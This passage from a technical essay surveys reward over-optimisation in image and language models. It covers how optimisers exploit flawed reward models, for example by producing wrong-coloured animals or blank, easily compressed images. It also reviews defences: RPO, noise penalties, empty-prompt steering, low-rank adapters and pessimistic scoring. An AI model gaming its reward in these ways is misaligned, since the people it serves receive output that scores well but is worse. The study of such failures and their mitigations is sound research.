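Here $q$ is the distribution of preferred answers, $L(r)$ is the Bradley–Terry loss on the recorded comparisons, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the adversary. The game subtracts the average reward of the preferred answers because comparisons only determine differences between scores. Where the data leave an answer's quality uncertain, the adversary can give it a low score without raising $L(r)$ much, so the model gains nothing from answers that might be overrated.

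This game looks hard to solve, but it reduces to a simple loss. Under conditions discussed below, the order of the maximum and minimum doesn't matter, so the model can respond to each possible $r$. Its best response is the tilted distribution, for which the expected reward minus the KL penalty equals $\gamma\log Z$. Rearranging the formula for the tilted distribution also gives

$$r(y)=\gamma\log\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{base}}(y)}+\gamma\log Z$$

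Substituting this into the term for the preferred answers cancels $\gamma\log Z$. Apart from a constant, what remains is

$$-\eta\gamma\,E_{y\sim q}[\log p(y)]+L_{\text{DPO}}(p)$$

The first term is the ordinary supervised loss on preferred answers. The second is the DPO loss, which is the Bradley–Terry loss with the reward written in terms of the model. Liu, Lu and colleagues call the combination regularised preference optimisation, or RPO.

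An example with three possible answers, a, b and c, illustrates the benefit. Their true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the base model produces them with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The only recorded comparison prefers a to b. A model can minimise the DPO loss by never producing b, but the loss doesn't determine how to divide the probability between a and c. An even split would minimise the loss, yet its average true reward would be 0.5, below the base model's 0.675. Among the solutions that minimise the DPO loss, the supervised term selects the one that gives all the probability to a.

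A stronger KL penalty wouldn't have the same effect as the supervised term, according to Liu, Lu and colleagues. In DPO, each pair pushes the model to raise the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, and the KL weight changes only the size of that push. Both answers can therefore become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. The supervised term adds a push in a different direction, which directly raises the preferred answer's probability.

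The argument supports HyperAlign only loosely. The supervised term appears because the adversary can change the reward function. HPSv2 is fixed while HyperAlign trains, and with a fixed reward the same game leads to the base model's tilted distribution, with no supervised term. HyperAlign also lacks the DPO loss and the KL penalty that the derivation needs.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

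Liu, Lu and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the resulting model can be than any chosen competitor $p'$. With $N$ comparisons, the gap in true reward is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt6\,(1+e^R)^2(C^2+1)\,\iota+4\,\mathrm{KL}(p'\,\|\,p_{\text{base}})}{4\sqrt N}$$

with high probability. Rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and $\iota$ grows with the variety of reward functions under consideration and the confidence required. The coefficient $C$ measures coverage. It is large if a reward function can fit the recorded comparisons well and still be badly wrong about the competitor's answers.

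The proof assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the true reward is among the functions considered. It also requires $C$ to be finite, so it gives no guarantee relative to excellent answers the dataset doesn't cover. Swapping the maximum and minimum requires a further condition on the set of reward functions, which holds if the set is convex, as it is for linear reward models.

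The bound shrinks at a reasonable rate, halving when the data quadruple, but the factor $(1+e^R)^2$ can make it very loose. If the range of rewards is 5, which allows preferences as strong as 99.3%, the bound stays above 5 until there are about 7.5 million comparisons, even with ideal coverage. The true gap can't exceed 5, so the bound is uninformative with fewer comparisons than that. The larger dataset in the paper's experiments has about 60,000 prompts, so the theorem is better evidence for the form of the loss than for its effect at a realistic scale.

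### Tests on language models

RPO's practical gains were small but consistent. Liu, Lu and colleagues trained two chat models of about 7 billion parameters each with both DPO and RPO, keeping the settings the same except for the supervised term. With GPT-4 as the judge, RPO's answers won 56% of comparisons with DPO's for one model and 54% for the other. Each result comes from 150 examples, so chance alone could easily produce a 56% win rate. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10, RPO raised the scores from 7.28 to 7.38 and from 7.69 to 7.92. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 questions, the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for the first model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the second.

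Their direct evidence about over-optimisation is weaker. The probability of the preferred answers kept falling during DPO training, which they treat as a consequence of over-optimisation, and RPO reduced the fall. But RPO's extra term rewards the model for raising this probability, so it would probably reduce the fall whether or not the answers improved.

Later work casts further doubt on that measure. Im, Danieli and colleagues found in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) that a small set of outlier tokens accounts for a significant part of the change in probability. This explains how DPO can make preferred answers less likely and still improve the model's writing. Their regulariser maintains the total probability of the preferred and rejected answers, adjusted for length, so it uses both answers in each comparison, unlike RPO's supervised term.

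*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) independently tests DPO and RPO on Alpaca-7B, another chat model. Both improved it, and the supervised term improved it further. The paper also warns that methods in this family can overfit their training data, favour unfamiliar answers and depend heavily on the quality of the recorded preferences, much as *InPO* found for images.

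The supervised term seems to work best at a low weight. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tested five weights between 0.01 and 0.5 alongside DPO, and the best result on AlpacaEval 2.0 came at 0.03. At 0.5, the weighted supervised loss was about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training, so at 0.03 it would start at about 6% of the DPO loss.

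## The case for limiting what the optimiser can change

Anchoring a model to its own distribution or to preferred images still lets the optimiser make almost any change, but with a penalty. Another defence is to make harmful changes impossible. If the optimiser can move only in directions that produce sensible images, even a flawed reward should lead to a sensible image.

Gradient search is powerful because it can combine many small changes. With 16,384 numbers to adjust, its best step can raise the score 128 times as much as a typical random step of the same length. If it can use only 64 randomly chosen directions, its best step raises the score about 8 times as much as the typical step. Both figures are the square root of the number of available directions. A random restriction like this makes errors in the reward model harder to exploit, but it makes real improvements equally hard to find.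 A useful restriction has to keep directions that add a missing object or improve the lighting, and remove those that add invisible textures. Researchers have tried to do this by restricting the sampler's noise, the text embeddings that guide it and the model's weights.

### Keeping the noise plausible

Optimising only the noise gives some protection against over-optimisation, because a frozen generator turns ordinary noise into ordinary images. Tang and colleagues showed in 2024 that this protection fails once the noise stops being ordinary. Their method, Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), optimises both the starting noise and the fresh noise its sampler adds at each of 50 steps, which is more than 800,000 numbers for Stable Diffusion v1.5. They chose this version because it raised the reward faster than optimising the starting noise alone.

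They then demonstrated the failure on two models. For their toy model, which produces points in a ring, they used a reward that peaked well outside the ring. After 1,000 gradient steps, every sample had left the ring. They also gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "black duck" and rewarded brightness, measured as the average pixel value. The duck looked blue after about 20 steps and white after 50.

Tang and colleagues attribute over-optimisation to noise vectors that random sampling would almost never produce. Such vectors can still have a high probability density. The all-zero vector has the highest density of any, but sampling never comes near it because a random draw of 16,384 numbers almost always has a length close to 128. When they used the all-zero vector as noise, the image showed nothing recognisable. They also got a poor image from a vector of typical length that they built by repeating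 the same quarter four times.

To detect such vectors, DNO cuts the noise into $m$ pieces $z_i$ of $k$ numbers each, two by default. If the noise is ordinary, the pieces should average out to roughly zero, and their covariance matrix should be close to the identity matrix $I$. DNO measures the departures from both:

$$M_1=\Big\|\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m z_i\Big\|,\qquad M_2=\Big\|\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m z_iz_i^\top-I\Big\|$$

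It then uses standard bounds on the probability that random noise would depart this far:

$$p_1=\min\{2e^{-mM_1^2/2k},\,1\},\qquad p_2=\min\{2e^{-mb^2/2},\,1\}$$

where $b=\max\{\sqrt{1+M_2}-1-\sqrt{k/m},\,0\}$. The published formulas have a maximum in place of each outer minimum, evidently a misprint, because the bounds could then never fall below 1.

For a latent of 16,384 numbers, a random draw typically has an $M_1$ of about 0.016, and $p_1$ is usually 1. An $M_1$ of 0.05 lowers $p_1$ to 0.012, and an $M_1$ of 0.1 to about three in a billion. The all-zero vector passes the test of the mean perfectly but fails the test of the covariance, with a $p_2$ of about $10^{-282}$.

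One way of cutting up the noise could miss a pattern that another would reveal. Random noise is equally probable in any order, so DNO also applies the tests to shuffled copies. Writing $\Pi$ for a random shuffle, it maximises

$$r(M(z))+\gamma\,E_\Pi\big[\log p_1(M_1(\Pi z))+\log p_2(M_2(\Pi z))\big]$$

and estimates the average from 100 shuffles at each step. Ordinary noise has little or no penalty, so the optimiser can move freely until the noise becomes suspicious.

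The shuffling also has a drawback, because the penalty averaged over all shuffles depends only on which numbers the noise contains, not where they are. The optimiser could move all the low numbers to the left half of a latent and all the high ones to the right half without changing the average penalty, although random sampling would almost never produce that pattern.

The penalty worked well when the reward contradicted the prompt. Tang and colleagues rewarded brightness for prompts such as "black rabbit" and darkness for prompts such as "white chicken", using 1,000 random seeds. The penalty slowed the rise in reward slightly, but the images matched their prompts much better throughout, according to the CLIP score and a separate image–text matching model. Among images with almost the same reward, those made without the penalty were more likely to show an animal of the wrong colour.

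The penalty made less difference with learned rewards. Unpenalised noise drifted more slowly under the Aesthetic Score, HPSv2 and PickScore, and Tang and colleagues suggest that the Aesthetic Score itself penalises strange images. When they optimised the Aesthetic Score, the penalty kept HPSv2 and PickScore from falling, but the Aesthetic Score still rose from 5.37 to 8.59 in about five minutes, while best-of-N reached 6.53 in ten. A learned reward can evidently still be raised a lot while the noise stays plausible. Zhai and colleagues' objection that close noises can produce very different images also applies.

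### Noise steering for one-step models

One-step image models, trained to imitate a slower diffusion model, have much less noise to optimise. *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) adjusts only the starting noise of such models. This avoids the unstable gradients of backpropagating through many denoising steps, and generating an image takes 20 to 50 seconds.

ReNO's noise penalty considers only the length of the noise. For a noise vector $z$ of $d$ numbers, it adds the logarithm of the probability density of that length, apart from a constant, to the reward:

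$$K(z)=(d-1)\log\|z\|-\frac{\|z\|^2}{2}$$

This is highest when the length is $\sqrt{d-1}$, or 128 for a latent of 16,384 numbers. Noise that is 1% too long loses about 1.6 points, and noise that is 5% too long loses about 40. The direction of the vector doesn't affect the score, so the optimiser can still move in 16,383 of the 16,384 dimensions. The repeated noise that produced a poor image in Tang and colleagues' test would score almost as well as a random draw.

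ReNO therefore relies on other restraints too. It stops after 50 steps, limits the size of each gradient and combines four rewards: ImageReward, HPSv2, PickScore and the CLIP score. With the one-step model SD-Turbo, optimising the CLIP score alone raised the T2I-CompBench score for matching colours to objects from 0.55 to 0.66, but lowered the Aesthetic Score from 5.65 to 5.48. Using all four rewards raised the colour score to 0.78 and the Aesthetic Score to 5.70. ImageReward alone achieved 0.77 and 5.61, so it gave most of the colour improvement by itself, but adding the other three rewards kept the Aesthetic Score from falling.

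The results are good evidence that moderate noise optimisation can improve real quality. In a study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, people preferred ReNO's images to those from SD-Turbo alone in 77% of comparisons. ReNO also increased variety. The average similarity between images generated from 50 starting noises per prompt, measured with the vision network DINO, fell from 0.770 to 0.712. Eyring and colleagues suggest that optimisation adds structure to the noises and moves them further apart. The experiments don't separate the effect of the noise penalty from those of the other restraints.

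*Noise Hypernetworks* replaces this search with a trained network $f$ that reads the starting noise and the prompt and adds a correction to the noise. Its training loss is

$$L=E\Big[\tfrac12\|f(z)\|^2-r\big(M(z+f(z))\big)\Big]$$

The first term approximates the KL divergence between the corrected noise and ordinary noise. If $f$ added 0.01 to every number in a latent of 16,384, the divergence would be exactly 0.82 nats. If it added 0.1, the divergence would be 82 nats. For corrections that vary with the noise, the exact expression is

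$$\mathrm{KL}=E\Big[\tfrac12\|f\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}(J)-\log|\det(I+J)|\Big]$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f$ with respect to the noise.

Sending two distributions through the same generator can't increase the KL divergence between them, so the divergence between the noise distributions is an upper limit on the divergence between the image distributions. Zhai and colleagues' objection doesn't contradict this limit because it concerns individual noises. Two close noises may produce very different images that are both common under the base model.

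The guarantee is weaker in practice because the loss leaves out the terms involving $J$. If a small change in the noise changes the correction by at most $L_f$ times as much, these terms are at most $d(-\log(1-L_f)-L_f)$, where $d$ is the number of values in the latent. For $d=16{,}384$, this bound is 0.8 nats at $L_f=0.01$ but 88 nats at $L_f=0.1$. Training starts from zero correction and penalises large corrections, but it does not enforce a limit on $L_f$.

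The method still resisted reward hacking when the reward was simply how red an image was. *Noise Hypernetworks* trained the one-step model SANA-Sprint on this reward, either by correcting the noise or by fine-tuning the image model with an equally large adapter. Fine-tuning needed a learning rate ten times lower, or it produced pure red images within a few steps. Even then, the ImageReward score fell a lot as images got redder, whereas noise correction made images redder without a significant drop.

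Noise correction also improved SANA-Sprint's GenEval score from 0.70 to 0.75, compared with 0.79 for best-of-50 and 0.81 for ReNO. ReNO, which has more freedom to change the noise, did better on a test that its reward models did not directly score, but it took about 30 seconds per image, against 0.3 for noise correction. Noise correction also lost some variety, as DINO similarity rose from 0.780 to 0.825.

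### Steering through the empty prompt

Kim and colleagues argue against optimising noise or latents because most directions in those spaces have no meaning. Their method, Null-TTA, instead optimises the text embedding of the empty prompt, which most text-to-image models use for classifier-free guidance. They hope the optimiser can then raise the reward only by changing the image in meaningful ways.

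For this technique, developers train one network to predict noise both with a prompt and without one. At each denoising step, the sampler makes both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon(x_t,\phi)+s\big(\epsilon(x_t,c)-\epsilon(x_t,\phi)\big)$$

Here $c$ is the embedding of the prompt, $\phi$ is the embedding of the empty prompt and $s$ is the guidance scale. At $s=7.5$, a common setting for Stable Diffusion v1.5, the formula becomes $7.5\,\epsilon(x_t,c)-6.5\,\epsilon(x_t,\phi)$, so any change in the prediction for the empty prompt changes the result by 6.5 times as much, in the opposite direction. People already use this by replacing the empty prompt with a negative prompt, which describes what they want the image to avoid.

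Null-TTA in effect learns a negative prompt for each image, written in numbers instead of words. At each step it adjusts $\phi'$, its copy of the empty embedding, to maximise

$$\lambda_1 r(\hat x_0)-\lambda_2\,\frac{1-\alpha_t}{2\alpha_t(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\big\|\tilde\epsilon(x_t,\phi')-\tilde\epsilon(x_t,\phi)\big\|^2-\frac{\lambda_2}{2\sigma_\phi^2}\|\phi'-\phi\|^2$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the ratio of $\bar\alpha_t$ to its value one denoising step closer to the clean image. The middle term is a denoising penalty. It is the KL divergence between the next denoising step with the new embedding and the same step with the original one. The last term is an embedding penalty, which keeps $\phi'$ close to the original $\phi$. Kim and colleagues derive both from a KL penalty on the whole sampling path, so Null-TTA also stays close to the base model in the sense that DAS does.

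The optimiser takes more steps on the embedding as sampling proceeds, from five at the beginning up to a chosen maximum near the end, because the predicted clean images become more reliable. Both penalties weaken over the same period, and with the default settings they are zero for the last 13 of 100 denoising steps. The optimiser is therefore least restrained when it takes the most steps, although the composition of the image is usually settled by then.

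After each round, Null-TTA draws three candidates for the next noisy latent and keeps the one whose predicted clean image scores highest. The embedding space doesn't restrict this greedy search, because it selects among noisy latents.

In the main test, which used PickScore as the reward, Null-TTA scored highest on every measure. PickScore values here are on a scale a hundred times smaller than in the HyperAlign results.

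| Method | PickScore (used for steering) | ImageReward | Aesthetic Score | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 0.218 | 0.339 | 5.23 | 0.279 |
| DAS | 0.258 | 0.871 | 5.38 | 0.289 |
| DNO | 0.289 | 0.396 | 5.08 | 0.290 |
| Null-TTA | 0.315 | 0.946 | 5.43 | 0.294 |

DNO showed the usual signs of over-optimisation, with a large gain in PickScore, a lower Aesthetic Score and little improvement in ImageReward. Null-TTA raised PickScore further and almost tripled ImageReward. In a blind study, 16 people made 800 evaluations of images from the three steering methods and ranked Null-TTA's first 42% of the time, compared with 31% for DNO and 27% for DAS. They clearly preferred Null-TTA, but its lead over DNO was much smaller than the difference in scores.

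### How much the embedding space contributes

Kim and colleagues say the structure of the embedding space naturally limits the optimiser to meaningful changes. But in Stable Diffusion v1.5 the embedding has 77 positions with 768 numbers each, or 59,136 in total, more than three times as many as the latent, and the space allows embeddings that match no text a person could write. The layers that connect text to the image restrict the optimiser, because every change has to pass through them.

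The optimiser can still reach a high reward under that restriction. With HPSv2 as the reward and up to 115 optimisation steps per denoising step, Null-TTA scored 0.428, compared with 0.375 for DNO and 0.279 for the base model. So if the embedding space protects quality, it must be because hacks are harder to find there than real improvements.

The ablations give a rough estimate of what each part contributes. They used HPSv2 as the reward, ImageReward as the held-out score and at most 25 optimisation steps. Without greedy search, ImageReward rose from the base model's 0.332 to 0.585. With a greedy search over three candidates, it rose to 0.741, so the search accounts for about 38% of the full method's gain in ImageReward but only about 10% of its gain in HPSv2. Wider searches didn't help further. With 50 candidates, HPSv2 was slightly higher but ImageReward fell to 0.671, which Kim and colleagues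 interpret as mild over-optimisation.

The penalties appear to matter more, but their results are hard to interpret because changing $\lambda_2$ alters both penalties. Changing $\sigma_\phi^2$ alters only the embedding penalty, where the formula divides $\lambda_2$ by $\sigma_\phi^2$. The table gives the resulting strengths relative to the default.

| Embedding penalty | Denoising penalty | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
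|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | One fifth | 0.343 | 0.642 |
| One fifth | Default | 0.340 | 0.303 |
| Default | Default | 0.346 | 0.741 |
| Five times | Default | 0.337 | 0.781 |
| Five times | Five times | 0.339 | 0.787 |

Weakening only the embedding penalty erased the gain in ImageReward and left the score below the base model's. This is strong evidence that the embedding space is not safe by itself. Yet weakening the denoising penalty as well brought ImageReward back up to 0.642, whereas weakening a useful penalty should lower the score. The two penalties may interact unexpectedly, or the scores may vary a lot between runs, since each is an average over only three random seeds. No run removed both penalties, which would test the embedding space directly.

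A reward unrelated to image quality is a harder test. Kim and colleagues used Null-TTA to reduce the size of images' JPEG files, estimating the gradient from small random changes to the embedding. The average file shrank from 81 to 34 kilobytes, but ImageReward fell from 0.338 to −0.893 and the Aesthetic Score from 5.24 to 4.65. DNO shrank the files slightly more, to 30 kilobytes, but lowered ImageReward further, to −1.541. The embedding space and its penalties may have reduced the loss of quality, but they did not prevent it. Plain, empty pictures compress well, and a text embedding can easily steer a model towards them. Restricting the optimiser to meaningful changes offers little protection when a meaningful change that people don't want increases the reward.

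### Low-rank changes to the weights

Fine-tuning can change billions of weights, but low-rank adapters restrict it to a small family of changes. An adapter changes a weight matrix $W$ to $W+BA$. If $W$ is 1,000 by 1,000 and the adapter has rank 4, $A$ reduces each input of 1,000 numbers to four, and $B$ turns those four into a change in the output. The adapter therefore ignores 996 dimensions of the input, and all its changes to the output are combinations of the same four patterns.

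Many ways of exploiting a reward model are simple, so limiting an adapter's rank may not prevent them. A rank-1 adapter can detect a feature present in nearly every image and add the same pattern in response, which may be enough to oversaturate the colours. Limiting the rank also doesn't limit the size of the change. Multiplying $B$ by 100 makes the change 100 times as large and leaves its rank the same.

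Experiments mostly suggest that limiting what the optimiser can change does not prevent over-optimisation. Xie and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion only through low-rank adapters (LoRA), but the images still matched their prompts less well after training on the HPSv2 reward alone. Jena and colleagues found severe mode collapse in models fine-tuned with LoRA, even though LoRA limits the image distributions a model can produce.

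*Noise Hypernetworks* varied the rank directly. It trained adapters on SANA-Sprint with the same combination of rewards as ReNO, and used them either to correct the noise or to change the image model. The unsteered model scored 0.70 on GenEval.

| Adapter rank | GenEval, correcting the noise | GenEval, changing the image model |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 64 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
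| 8 | 0.70 | 0.59 |

The adapter with the fewest parameters did the most damage, whereas the last column would improve towards the bottom if low rank prevented hacking. One possible explanation is that a small adapter can't learn changes suited to each prompt, so it raises the reward with crude changes that affect every image. Another is that many implementations multiply $BA$ by a constant divided by the rank. If that constant stays fixed, a lower rank makes the adapter's change larger.

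When the adapter corrected the noise, lowering its rank only removed the benefit, returning the score to the unsteered model's 0.70. This suggests that what an adapter changes matters more than its rank. However, noise correction also penalised the size of the change. Direct fine-tuning apparently had no equivalent penalty, because the KL divergence between one-step generators is too hard to compute. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the advantage came from changing the noise and how much from the penalty.

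Limiting the magnitude of an adapter's weights restrains the model more directly than limiting the adapter's rank. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (DRaFT, 2023) used adapters of rank 8 and 32 with weight decay, which shrinks the adapter's weights throughout training. Since an adapter whose weights are all zero leaves the original model unchanged, this pulls the model's weights back towards their pretrained values.

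Developers can also shrink an adapter after training by using $W+cBA$, with $c$ between 0 and 1. At $c=0$ the model is the base model again, and at $c=0.5$ every weight has moved half as far. Developers can compare several strengths this way without retraining. But scaling shrinks the adapter's useful changes along with the harmful ones, so it can undo some over-optimisation without improving the changes that remain.

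## The case for discounting scores that may be wrong

Limiting what the optimiser can change leaves the reward model's errors in place, and a long search can still find the ones within those limits. In another defence, called pessimism, developers estimate how wrong each score might be, subtract that amount, and then optimise the lowered score as hard as they like.

The appeal comes from a short argument. Suppose the score $\hat r(x)$ is never further than $u(x)$ from the true quality $r(x)$, and the optimiser picks the output $\hat x$ with the highest lowered score, $\hat r-u$. Then for any other output $x$,

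$$r(\hat x)\ \ge\ \hat r(\hat x)-u(\hat x)\ \ge\ \hat r(x)-u(x)\ \ge\ r(x)-2u(x)$$

The first step holds because the lowered score never exceeds true quality, the second because $\hat x$ has the highest lowered score, and the third because the reward model can underrate $x$ by at most $u(x)$. So $\hat x$ is at most $2u(x)$ worse than $x$, however many outputs the optimiser searched. The optimiser can choose an overrated output only if its score is still the highest after the discount.

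The argument depends on a reliable $u$, but nobody can observe the reward model's errors directly. The methods below differ mainly in how they estimate these errors.

### Conservative scores for new designs

Offline design has the same problem in a simpler form. A laboratory has records of past experiments, such as protein sequences and how brightly each protein glowed. It trains a network $f$ to predict the result $y$ of a design $x$, then searches for the design with the best predicted result without running new experiments. Gradient search soon finds designs that perform terribly despite excellent predictions.

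Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, train the network to give low values to the designs an optimiser would find. Their loss is

$$L=\tfrac12\,E_{\text{data}}\big[(f(x)-y)^2\big]+\alpha\Big(E_{x\sim\mu}[f(x)]-E_{\text{data}}[f(x)]\Big)$$

The first term fits the recorded results. The algorithm obtains the designs in $\mu$ by starting from recorded designs and taking 50 gradient steps that raise the current prediction. The second term lowers the predictions for these designs, and the third raises those for recorded designs so that the network doesn't underestimate everything. The algorithm adjusts $\alpha$ to keep the average prediction on $\mu$ no more than a set amount above the average on the data. For continuous designs, this amount is half a standard deviation of the recorded results.

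The final search starts from the best recorded design and also takes 50 steps, which keeps it in the region where the network learned to be conservative. The optimiser therefore has less freedom than the general argument implies. Trabucco and colleagues prove that, with a large enough $\alpha$, the average prediction for the designs the optimiser finds is no higher than their average true value. The proof relies on an idealised model of neural networks, and the network can still overrate individual designs.

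The length of the search mattered much less with the conservative network. With an ordinary network, real performance rose and then fell as the search continued, but with the conservative one it stayed high. However, search became more stable when the researchers allowed a larger gap between the two averages. This fits the explanation poorly, because a larger gap means less conservatism.

The tests of conservative models covered seven design tasks, including proteins, superconductors and robot bodies. Each competing method proposed 128 designs per task, and the main results count only the best of them. By that measure, conservative models had a normalised average of 0.985, compared with 0.750 for gradient search on an ordinary network. For the median design, the averages were 0.590 and 0.464. In the task of designing a controller for a hopping robot, the median design scored 0.375, while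 the best design already in the data scored 1.0. A laboratory can test 128 candidates and keep the best, but someone who asks an image model for one picture will get something closer to the median.

### BRAID combines two penalties

Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, bring pessimism to diffusion models. Their method, BRAID, fine-tunes the model to maximise

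$$E_{x\sim p}\big[\hat r(x)-u(x)\big]-\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{base}})$$

The optimum is the tilted distribution with the lowered score in place of the reward.

The KL penalty and the doubt penalty guard against different failures. Suppose the base model learned from every kind of picture, but the reward model learned only from rated photographs. An abstract painting is typical of the base model's training data, so the KL penalty does little to discourage it, even though its score is close to a guess. The doubt penalty discounts such uncertain scores. However, it doesn't measure whether an image is plausible, so Uehara and colleagues keep the KL penalty to rule out invalid designs.

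They estimate doubt in two ways. One trains several reward models on resampled versions of the data and uses the lowest score. The other measures how well the training data cover an output's features, as represented in the last layer of the reward model. In a simple case, with features of length 1 and $n$ training examples that match the output exactly, the penalty is

$$u=c\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{n+\lambda}}$$

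where $c$ sets its strength and $\lambda$ is a smoothing constant. At $\lambda=1$, 99 matching examples reduce the penalty to a tenth of its value for an output unlike anything in the data.

If $u$ really does bound the error on every valid design, the fine-tuned model's average true reward falls short of any competitor's by at most

$$\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(p'\,\|\,p_{\text{base}})+2\sqrt{C}\,\sqrt{E_{\text{data}}[u(x)^2]}$$

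Here $p'$ is the competitor, and $C$ is the largest ratio of any design's frequency under $p'$ to its frequency in the scored data. With $C=100$, the second term is 20 times the typical doubt on that data.

Uehara and colleagues tested BRAID on DNA sequences that control gene activity, RNA sequences that affect protein production, and images. For DNA and RNA, they removed the best-performing sequences from the training data and judged the generated sequences with a separate network trained on other measurements. Both versions of BRAID beat fine-tuning with the same KL penalty but no penalty for uncertainty, so the advantage comes from the uncertainty penalty.

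The image test used Stable Diffusion v1.5 and a reward model trained on rated photographs. Uehara and colleagues measured true quality with the Aesthetic Score, but because that score ignores the prompt, they gave an image zero if a vision-language model could not find the requested object in it. Without the doubt penalty, the learned reward rose quickly while many images lost their subject. Images made with BRAID kept their subject and scored higher on true quality. However, the researchers set the strength of the penalties using a limited number of queries to the "true" reward, which a developer with only old data could not make.

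### Ensembles and the errors their members share

BRAID uses a form of reward ensemble, taking the lowest of several reward models' scores. This approach relies on the models giving similar scores to familiar outputs, where the data determine the scores, and different scores to unfamiliar ones. Because the lowest score is used, an output needs a high score from every model, which is harder to get by exploiting the quirks of one.

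Disagreement reveals only the errors that differ between ensemble members. Suppose each member's error is the sum of a shared part and an individual part, both with variance 1. A single reward model has an error variance of 2. The average of five has a variance of 1.2, and adding more members cannot reduce it below 1. If all the members learned to overrate long answers, their agreement will look like confidence. BRAID's image reward models are all small networks on top of CLIP, so an image that CLIP represents badly could get a wrong score from all of them.

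Trabucco and colleagues included two ensembles among their baselines. On the task of designing a four-legged robot's body, the best of 128 designs scored 0.293 with one ordinary network, 0.479 with the minimum over an ensemble and 0.445 with the mean. The ensembles closed only part of the gap to the best design in the data, which scored 0.565. Across the seven tasks, the mean did slightly better than the minimum (0.852 against 0.829), which suggests that much of the benefit came from averaging out noise rather than from pessimism.

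Research on language models also supports this defence. Yu, Wu and Block, in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), cite *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste and colleagues, 2023) as an example. They also report the conclusion of *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023) that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Their own objection is to the computation required. A good reward model can take as much computation to train as a language model, so organisations typically train only one for each domain.

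### Discounting scores that depend on tiny details

A single reward model also contains a clue about its own reliability. If a change too small to see would sharply lower an image's score, the score probably depends on something other than what people value. Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, therefore replace each score with the lowest one nearby:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|<\rho} r(x+\delta)\ \approx\ r\!\left(x-\rho\,\frac{\nabla r(x)}{\|\nabla r(x)\|}\right)\ \approx\ r(x)-\rho\,\|\nabla r(x)\|$$

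The last expression is a discount proportional to the steepness of the score. With $\rho=0.01$, an image that scores 5 where the slope is 100 drops to 4, while one that scores 4.8 where the slope is 10 drops only to 4.7.

The method changes how an image model is fine-tuned by backpropagation and leaves the reward model unchanged. At each training step, it generates an image, shifts it slightly in the direction that lowers its score, and computes the gradient at the shifted image. It also shifts the image model's weights in the direction that lowers the reward before computing the update. Each shift helped on its own, and using both worked best.

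Kim and Sim tested whether steepness is a sign of over-optimisation by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion v1.5 on HPSv2 with a version of DRaFT. As the HPSv2 score became steeper around the generated images during training, the held-out scores fell, with correlations of −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward. Longer training could explain both trends, so the correlations don't establish that steepness causes the held-out scores to fall.

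The results of changing the training for Stable Diffusion v1.5, on prompts from HPSv2's dataset, are more informative. ReFL is another fine-tuning method that backpropagates through the reward model.

| Method | HPSv2.1 (used for training) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp, flattened reward | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
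| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.794 |
| ReFL, flattened reward | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.903 |

AlignProp alone lowered PickScore below the base model's, and flattening the reward reversed this. The training reward rose as well, so flattening also makes the optimisation more effective. The gains were much smaller for ReFL, which already worked well. AlignProp's poor results without flattening may account for part of its large improvement.

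In a study with 17 people, images from larger models trained with flattened rewards won 57% to 68% of comparisons with images from ordinary training. Kim and Sim describe the study as supporting evidence and say it is too small for firm conclusions.

Flattening should help more against fragile errors, such as faint textures that raise the score, than against broad ones. If a reward model scores oversaturated pictures too highly, a slightly less saturated picture will also score highly, so the discount will be small.

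### What an imperfect reward model allows

When a language model selects among finished answers, no gradient is involved, and the reward model's errors matter only on answers that the base model can produce. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how well any selection method can do in this setting. They measure the reward model's quality by its average squared error on the base model's own answers:

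$$\varepsilon^2=E_{y\sim p_{\text{base}}}\big[(\hat r(y)-r(y))^2\big]$$

This average can hide serious mistakes. With rewards between 0 and 1, a reward model with an $\varepsilon^2$ of 0.01 can be completely wrong about 1% of answers, which is enough to mislead a large search.

The other important quantity is coverage, which measures how far selection has to move from the base model to match a competitor $p'$:

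$$C=E_{y\sim p'}\left[\frac{p'(y)}{p_{\text{base}}(y)}\right]$$

If the base model is right 5% of the time, and the competitor gives only the correct answers, in the same relative proportions as the base model, then $C=20$. Huang and colleagues prove that when $C$ is at least 16, no method can guarantee a gap smaller than $\tfrac14\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$ between its true reward and the competitor's. With $C=20$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this limit is 0.11, and more computation can't lower it.

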